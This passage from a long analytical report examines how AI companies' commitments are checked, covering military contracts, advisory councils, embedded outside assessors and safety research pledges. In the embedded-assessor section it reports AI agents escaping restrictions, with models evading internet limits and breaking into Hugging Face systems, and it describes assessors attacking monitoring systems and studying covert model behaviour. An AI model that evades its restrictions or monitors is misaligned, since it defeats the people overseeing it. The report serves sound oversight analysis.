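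The contract was looser than that list. It let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes" and based the limits largely on existing law and policy. The models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. Such a limit adds little to the rules the Pentagon already follows. OpenAI maintained that the contract locked in those rules as they stood at signing, so later changes to them would not allow more uses. This would be a real protection, but outsiders cannot verify it without the full contract.

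Many users and some employees criticised the deal, and Sam Altman admitted that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Within days OpenAI added wording that bars intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. It also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use the service without a further change to the contract. The amendment addressed Amodei's main example of lawful surveillance. The word "intentional" could still allow an agency to collect Americans' messages while pursuing a foreign target.

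OpenAI relies more on technology than Anthropic could. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety systems alongside them, and involves employees with security clearances in the work. Amodei dismissed these protections as "safety theater" in a staff memo that the press later published. He was criticizing a rival on the day Anthropic lost its own contract, but his criticism has some merit. If an analyst asks for a summary of ten thousand messages, a classifier cannot determine whether the agency collected them lawfully. Still, OpenAI's arrangement should give it some chance of noticing a flagrant violation, which Anthropic's did not.

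Other companies accepted the Pentagon's standard with less public argument. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly agreed in February to all lawful uses on classified systems. In April the news site The Information reported that Google, which had banned weapons work until 2025, had signed a classified agreement allowing its AI to be used for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly states that Google's AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings at the government's request. If the reports are right, the contract gives Google little power to prevent the uses it describes as unintended.

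In late February, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their leaders to stand with Anthropic on the two limits. Employees of both companies also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as filed "in their personal capacities". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement. In April, more than 600 Google employees asked Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work.

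OpenAI tightened its wording after the protests, though public anger and lost customers may have influenced it as much as its staff did. Google's employees had forced it to give up Project Maven in 2018, but this time it went ahead, just after the government had shown what it might do to a company that refused.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's dealings with Israel show how outsiders can prompt enforcement when the company cannot see what a customer is doing. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza.

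For more than a year, Microsoft's staff had been protesting about the company's work for the Israeli military. A group called No Azure for Apartheid interrupted company events, set up a camp at Microsoft's headquarters and occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several of the protesters.

Microsoft had already investigated once, and in May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. But it acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. The finding was therefore weak evidence that no harm had occurred, because those servers were among the places where evidence of harm was most likely to be.

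After The Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September Smith told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft cut off a ministry unit's access to specific storage and AI services. Smith explained that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country.

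The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own accounts, contracts and messages and did not read the customer's data, which Microsoft treats as private. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not get. A company that promises privacy, as most business customers would want, may therefore depend on a whistleblower inside a customer's organization to learn that the customer has broken the rules.

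The journalists probably contributed more to the result than the protesters did. Months of protest had led to a review that found nothing, while the cut-off came seven weeks after the article. The effects of the protests and the article are not fully separate, because the protests had made the subject embarrassing and employees would have kept asking about the article. But the protesters mostly objected to the contracts on moral grounds, while the journalists had evidence of a particular violation that Microsoft could check against its own records.

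Enforcement of this kind is also slow and incomplete. According to The Guardian, the unit had used Azure for the recordings since 2022, and it moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, before Microsoft acted. Microsoft continued to provide the Israeli military with other services, including cybersecurity. Journalists will rarely find sources inside a secret unit, so there may be several similar cases that nobody leaks for each one that becomes public.

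### What makes a limit hold

A contract's wording can't do much alone. Anthropic's two bans were clearer than OpenAI's, but Anthropic still had no way to find out whether the Pentagon obeyed them. Clear wording mainly helps honest officials, who may refuse an order if they can point to a term that forbids it, but a clause that only repeats the law doesn't help them do this.

Technical controls can restrain a customer who would ignore a contract. A developer that keeps its model in its own cloud can block some requests, and one that trains the model to refuse them can limit its use even on a classified server. But these controls are what worried the Pentagon. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer's power to shape a model's behaviour helps make the developer a supply chain risk, so one that can enforce its limits faces more legal danger than one that only writes them down. The controls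 are safest when the customer has agreed to them in advance, as the Pentagon apparently did with OpenAI.

The biggest weakness in all these arrangements is that the developer can't see how customers use its products. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft could see enough to enforce its own rule. The Pentagon has good reasons not to show its prompts to a private company, but a contract could let an inspector general, a congressional committee or an evaluator with security clearances examine a sample of the use and report whether it stayed within the limits. Hegseth's main objection was to a veto over operations, which the inspector would not need. The inspector would still depend on the government's cooperation, and an administration determined to evade the limits might withhold the worst cases.

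But such a report is of little use to a company that won't risk losing the customer. Anthropic kept its two limits because it was willing to lose the contract, and Microsoft acted against Unit 8200 because it was willing to lose part of its Israeli business. Both companies had many other customers. A small firm that sold mostly to the military probably could not have done the same. The threat of a blacklist that extends to private customers makes refusal expensive even for a large company.

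Even then, a company can only limit the use of its own model. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from companies that accepted its terms, and Unit 8200 could look for another cloud provider. A developer's refusal may delay a government, raise its costs or start a public argument. Stopping a government from using any company's AI for mass surveillance requires a law that forbids it, which would also exclude it from "any lawful use".

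## Advice and scrutiny from outside experts

AI companies also invite outsiders to judge their plans, and several have appointed advisory councils. Since 2026 some have let in embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside the company. These assessors study systems the public cannot see and have some right to publish what they find. In both cases the company normally chooses the outsiders and decides what to do with their advice.

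### What gives outside experts influence

Suppose a company plans a chatbot for children and asks five child psychologists for advice. If the company appoints them and can drop them, anyone who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften their criticism. If they see only a slide presentation, they won't discover that children in the trial had trouble switching the chatbot off. If the company consults them after it has announced a launch date, taking their advice will be expensive and embarrassing. The psychologists will also have more influence if they can publish their objections, so that parents hear of them, or if they can block the launch.

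Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, examine such choices for companies that build the most advanced models. They observe that an ethics board usually cannot force a company's directors to do anything. Its advice is more likely to matter if the ethics board can speak to the directors without going through management, because directors can replace senior executives. The directors also need to understand the risks and care about them.

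Some boards have binding powers. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, can overrule the company's decisions about content posted to Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft's Aether committee only advises the company's leaders on AI.

A board's veto is less useful if managers can keep projects away from the board or appoint members who will never say no. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board can even make a company less careful, because other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to do it. This is dangerous when board members work part-time and can only check whether the staff's conclusions look reasonable.

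### Google's council of 2019

After the dispute over Project Maven, Google set up its council to help it apply the AI principles it had published in 2018. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members. Most were academics, among them the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. The others included Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

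The council was to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019), the council would review Google's projects and report on whether they broke the principles, but it had no set agenda and no veto. Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, said the reports "will help keep us honest".

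Critics immediately objected to two of the members. Gibbens was an odd choice because Google's staff had just protested over the company's work with drone footage. James had opposed gay and transgender rights, and hundreds of Google employees signed a petition to remove her. Time reported that one of the eight people invited declined within a week. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google ended the council, saying it "can't function as we wanted". Google said it would find other ways to get outside opinions but didn't name any.

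This council broke up over its membership before it gave any advice, so a veto would not have saved it. There was a case for including James, because Google's products affect conservatives too, and a council acceptable to all of Google's staff might not have represented the public well. But the council was supposed to advise on fairness, and gay and transgender people had reason to doubt that she would protect them from biased software.

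Google picked all eight members itself, so it had to defend each of them as its own choice. It could have let universities, civil rights groups and professional bodies nominate some of them under published criteria. People would still have complained about individual members, but Google could have pointed to the nomination process rather than its own preference.

### The resignations at Axon

Axon makes Tasers and other equipment for the police. Its ethics board on AI and policing lasted about three years, much longer than Google's council. In June 2022, Axon announced that it would develop drones armed with Tasers for use in schools. Schuett and colleagues report that the company had not consulted the board first, and that nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon put the plan on hold as the resignations became public.

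Resigning is the main way advisers without a veto can put pressure on a company. It embarrasses the company and tells outsiders that something is wrong, even if the advisers can't reveal everything they know. But they can only do it once, and they lose their access when they go. Axon lost most of its critics this way, and later in 2022 it replaced them with a council that had a narrower job. The new council comments on only some of Axon's products and concentrates on ethics and racial equity.

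Axon could have avoided the dispute by showing the board its plan before announcing it. A written duty to consult the board on any new weapon would have made that step harder to skip. Axon might still have ignored the board's opinion, but the members could at least have given it while the plan was easy to change.

### OpenAI's council and the adult mode

OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts on 14 October 2025, while it was facing lawsuits over harm to young users. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) lists researchers in fields such as psychology, child development and digital health. They were to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI at all ages, through regular check-ins and meetings. OpenAI added that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make", which left the council without a veto.

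Within hours, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that he had not warned his staff. He defended the idea by writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". According to the Journal, he also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

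In January 2026, OpenAI briefed the council on its planned "adult mode", which the members reportedly opposed unanimously. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways around the age limit. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the members that it planned to go ahead despite their concerns.

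The worry about minors was well founded, because OpenAI's software for estimating users' ages had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so this error could have given up to 12 million of them access to erotic chats. OpenAI's employees raised other problems, including compulsive use and chats replacing real relationships. The company was also struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of child abuse or sex without consent. It planned to limit the first version to text.

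In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of erotic chats in ChatGPT, which it had planned for the first quarter, but insisted the feature was still coming. It said it wanted to focus on other products, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company now said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product.

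OpenAI had not revived the plan by September. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported on 6 September that OpenAI had set no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. The company could presumably still introduce the feature without rewriting its usage policy.

It is hard to say how much the council contributed to the decision. OpenAI did not change course in January, when the council was the only new objector that we know of, and it shelved the plan only after investors and employees had also complained. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* attributes the decision to the concerns of employees and investors, and mentions the council's opposition as background. OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, that week, so it may have been cutting side projects in general.

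However, OpenAI's eventual reasons resemble the council's. The members had warned about emotional dependency, and the company later said it needed to study emotional attachment. Investors and employees may also have taken the problem more seriously once they knew the company's own experts were unanimous. Most plausibly, the council's advice mattered mainly because people with more power over OpenAI agreed with it.

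The public learned of the vote from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had promised to share "what comes out of this work", but its announcement did not give members the right to publish their advice. If nobody had talked to the newspaper, OpenAI could have launched the feature and told parents, truthfully, that it had consulted leading experts on well-being. A right to publish a short dissent would have prevented that, and OpenAI could have accepted it much more easily than a veto.

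### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the company's board of directors, a formal power that Google's, Axon's and OpenAI's advisers lacked. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it had five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They could elect and remove some of the directors, and over time that share was to grow to a majority.

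Trustees who disagree with management can do more than try to persuade it, because the Trust can choose directors who share its concerns, and those directors can replace the chief executive. Managers know this, so they may take the trustees seriously even if the Trust never removes anybody.

This power is strong but indirect. The trustees do not approve each product, and if they objected to something like the adult mode, they would have to work through the directors, which might take months. Directors also have their own legal duties and may disagree with the people who elected them. Under the 2023 arrangement, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This limits the Trust's independence most when a lot of money is at stake, which is also when that independence would be most useful.

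Trustees who hear only from management have the same problem as the psychologists who see only a slide presentation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside assessors take serious or unresolved concerns to a body with the power to act on them, such as the Trust or, at OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

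### Why assessors moved inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test models mostly through an API before release. They could find out whether a model would help with a cyberattack, for example, but not how the company used the model on its own computers. Developers now let AI agents write code and run experiments internally, and some of those agents have escaped their restrictions. In one case, during internal tests, OpenAI's models got around limits on internet access and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

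The nonprofit evaluator METR conducted the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues point out that this investigation was limited because the evaluators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

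In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators permanently, and Altman soon made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it would show the information to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. It wanted evaluators who had technical expertise, held no shares in the company they were assessing and did not depend on it financially.

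EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the six-member METR team's equipment and workspace and can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions.

### The terms at OpenAI

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo and Transluce have published enough about their terms to compare those terms with METR's at Anthropic.

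| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Time | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models and selected tests and records |
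| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto over conclusions | Information from talks with staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo has six people on the project and will publish two reports.

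The rule about conversations with staff is more troubling. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, such as from a log. OpenAI has a legitimate reason for the rule, since an engineer may be wrong in casual conversation. But some problems leave no record, and in those cases OpenAI decides whether the public hears about them. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

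Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted report.

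Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results. Those results may be the most important, because a company's internal models are often more capable than the ones it sells. The committee will see the results, so they can still influence OpenAI, but outsiders will have to trust the committee to act on them.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. It can sample versions of the model from different points in the run, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models and will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve the training process, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

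In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He is probably right, because Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it more like a consultant than an inspector. OpenAI may broaden the access later, and it plans to carry out a more complete assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

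### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published its first major findings under the closer arrangement, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because if a company's models help build better models, dangerous abilities may emerge before the company or anyone else is prepared for them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed company staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test results, computing power, the number of employees and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

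METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain, and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. One measure combining many tests gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

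Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

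Anthropic has a good reason to redact. If the evidence describes a better way to train models, publishing it would help rivals move faster too, which is what METR was worried about. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers have only a "narrowly defined right" to redact sensitive information. A right to redact anything non-public is not narrow, since nearly everything an embedded assessor sees is non-public.

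Still, METR's right to disclose the redactions mattered a great deal, because without it readers might have assumed that the published evidence was all there was and judged the conclusion on that basis. They now know that the conclusion rests largely on METR's judgement. Someone outside Anthropic, such as a second evaluator with the same access, could also check the redactions and report whether they were justified.

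### The criticism of the August risk report

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers part of the report Anthropic had released in August. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed an early warning threshold.

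The review also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

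Anthropic's public wording was literally consistent with its central estimate. But the company was not confident that it was still below the line, and an ordinary reader would have taken "not yet" to mean that it was. Only someone with the private version could have noticed this, which makes it the clearest example so far of embedded access revealing something that outside testing could not.

METR (2026) had earlier criticised the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of Anthropic's models automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. Anthropic gave METR more access after that review. This is some evidence that the company accepts criticism, although cutting METR off would have looked terrible.

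### How independent are the assessors?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that the rules for accountants would normally disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. He also thinks METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

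The objection about social ties is partly right, since a friend of Anthropic's researchers may find it easier to believe them. But the field is small, and people who understand these models well enough to assess them often know the people who build them. METR's reviews of the February and August reports also suggest that its staff are willing to criticise Anthropic in public. Its finances also support its independence. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and it took no payment for the assessment.

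Gyges has a stronger argument about authority. Charnock and colleagues list other industries with on-site inspectors, including nuclear power, banking and meat production, and the American examples they cite are based on statutes. A bank cannot dismiss an examiner because it dislikes the examiner's conclusions, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can end an arrangement with an assessor or decline to renew it. An assessor who wants to return next year therefore has a reason to avoid a dispute over a redaction, even if nobody threatens to exclude them.

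Several assessors with overlapping work would reduce this problem. If METR and Apollo both have access to the same company, the company will find it more awkward to drop one, and each assessor can notice what the other has missed or played down. OpenAI's arrangement has this advantage in principle, though each of its assessors currently covers a separate subject.

### Is advice without power mainly for show?

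Plenty of evidence supports cynicism about expert councils. A company gets good publicity for appointing a council long before anybody knows whether the company will listen to it. Google announced its council at a conference and ended it in the month of its first planned meeting. OpenAI introduced experts on healthy relationships with AI on the same day its chief executive promised to allow erotica. Schuett and colleagues use the term "ethics washing" for principles that serve mainly as public relations, and a council can serve the same purpose. Even outside evaluators are wary. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

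The usual defense of advisers is that they do most of their good in private, by changing a plan before the public hears of it. For example, OpenAI consulted people who later joined its council about parental controls. They helped it choose which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that the company was also working with the council on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, who is notified if the adult may need support. METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring is a better example of outside scrutiny, because METR reported the weaknesses itself. OpenAI later allowed a similar exercise, which also found new vulnerabilities.

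The reply is reasonable, but it also suits the companies. If advice works in private, a company can claim to have listened many times without proving it, and it chooses which examples to publish. OpenAI's examples also concern how to do something it had already decided to do. When the council opposed the whole plan for the adult mode, OpenAI initially intended to go ahead anyway. Companies probably find it much easier to take advice that improves a product than advice to give one up.

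Embedded assessors are more likely than councils to influence a company. They examine its systems directly, spend weeks on one question and usually publish something that outsiders can compare with the company's statements. They also report problems the company has good reason to fix, such as security flaws. But a finding that calls for slowing down or withholding a model is more like the council's advice on erotica, and assessors have no more power than the council to enforce it.

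Charnock and colleagues propose a fairly cheap way to find out whether companies act on outside assessors' advice. The assessors would publish detailed reports at least every three months, including any recommendations the company had not yet dealt with. The company would name a senior employee responsible for its response, then publish which recommendations it would adopt and report on its progress.

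Councils could do something similar. OpenAI could publish its council's main recommendations every six months, with its answer to each. The delay would let it discuss unreleased products in confidence, and it could leave out details that would help a competitor. Some members might speak less frankly if they knew their advice would become public, and managers might avoid asking questions whose answers they would have to publish. Those are real drawbacks, but readers could finally count how often the company rejected a recommendation.

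## Promised research on preventing harm

AI companies have promised to study the harms of their products, from biased answers to future systems that people cannot control. They rarely state how much research they will do, by when, or what would count as success, so outsiders have little to check. OpenAI was unusually specific in 2023, when it pledged a fifth of its computing power to one research problem, but even that promise could be interpreted in very different ways.

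### The joint principles and the White House commitments

In June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, published a *Joint Recommendation for Language Model Deployment*. Most of it advises providers on how to run a service, including publishing and enforcing rules on use, evaluating their models and documenting known weaknesses, such as a tendency to write insecure code. The closest thing to a research promise is a recommendation that providers publicly disclose what they learn about safety and misuse.

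The companies called these principles recommendations, hoped other providers would adopt them, and expected to change them significantly. Such principles are easy to keep. For example, the companies listed approving applications in advance as one way providers "may" enforce their rules, so OpenAI could drop its own approval system five months later without breaking the principle. One of the few checkable details is that workers who label data should be able to opt out of a given task.

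The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments, three of which include research. The companies promised to advance research on how models reach decisions and how to make them harder to misuse. They also promised to prioritise research on societal risks and to support research on problems such as climate change and cancer. They gave no budget or deadline for this research. Their commitment to public reporting is easier to check, because they promised a report for each significant new model that the commitments cover, and anyone can see whether the report exists.

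The first seven companies signed in July 2023. The White House (2023) announced eight more that September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir. Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The US government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but, as Wang and colleagues note, did not undo the companies' commitments.

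### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions about each of the 16 companies. Two researchers answered every question independently and had to support each answer with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

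The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them did so because they did not make models that produce either.

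The companies averaged 55% on research into societal risks. Twelve of the 16 earned the point for advancing AI safety research, but only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. To earn that point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection had documents showing that they assessed safety before a launch and let their teams use a full range of tools against malicious users.

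Companies readily publish research but rarely describe who inside the company can stop a product, so the gap between twelve and two may partly reflect what they disclose. Anthropic earned two of the four points on societal risks, while Amazon and Meta each earned three. This is weak evidence that Amazon and Meta did more of this research, because the questions are so coarse.

The scoring was also generous to companies that did contradictory things. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research even though it had disbanded a prominent safety team that year. The point was fair because OpenAI had published safety research, but yes-or-no scoring doesn't show when a company has cut back.

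Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had already asked the first seven signatories in 2024 what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of investment in safety research and of technical measures such as testing models for weaknesses, but less progress on sharing information and public reporting. Her results largely agree with theirs, although both checks relied on what the companies chose to disclose. Neither could show how much of the research the companies would have done without signing.

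### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. The team was to work out how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. OpenAI wrote that nobody had a solution. It planned to build an AI system that could do this research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power, or compute. Over the following four years, OpenAI would dedicate to this problem 20% of the compute it had "secured to date".

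Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. It got far less through the company's quarterly compute budget, and OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected its requests for more. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

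Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but Leike wrote under his own name when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of the sources said the shortage of compute grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned, while one said it had existed from the start. In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker report that the team had received only about 1–2% of compute, on the company's oldest hardware.

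Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the team's roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company would merge the team into its broader research.

OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%, according to one of Kahn's sources, who gave several possible readings. The table shows three of them, as percentages of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The exact split in the last row is only an example.

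| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the compute in every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| A fifth in total, mostly at the end | 1% | 1% | 1% | 17% |

If the team received 1–2% in its first year, OpenAI fell far short under the first two readings but was on schedule under the third. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still keep the promise by devoting a lot of compute to the problem in the final months, though not through the Superalignment team, which no longer exists.

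In July 2024, five senators questioned OpenAI about its safety policies in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz. They asked how the company would dedicate 20% of its compute to safety research or, if it would not, what percentage it was dedicating. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years. OpenAI also said the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team's. Altman repeated this in a post reproduced by NDTV (2024), which mentioned "at least 20% of the computing resources" but did not reveal how much OpenAI had spent.

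OpenAI is partly right about its wording. In the 2023 announcement, it called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. However, it dedicated the compute to controlling superintelligent systems, and described this as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT. If any safety work now counts, OpenAI can use the 20% for work it would have done anyway, such as testing the next version of ChatGPT before selling it.

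Altman also left out the words "secured to date", which makes the promise sound larger than it was. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and has 1,000 now. The promise would cover 20 units, but someone who read only Altman's post might expect 200, a fifth of today's total.

OpenAI may not have broken the literal promise, but it did not give the team what most readers of the announcement would have expected, and it later described the promise in a way that made it easier to keep. It could have prevented most of this dispute by stating how many hours of chip time it would provide each year and which projects counted.

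### Later pledges of compute and money

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how it divides its compute, the kind of figure that might have settled the argument about OpenAI. The measure appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July.

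The figure describes a single week and is not a promise to maintain that share. It also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work. Research that made Claude follow instructions more reliably, for example, would make the model both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures, and they could check which work it counts.

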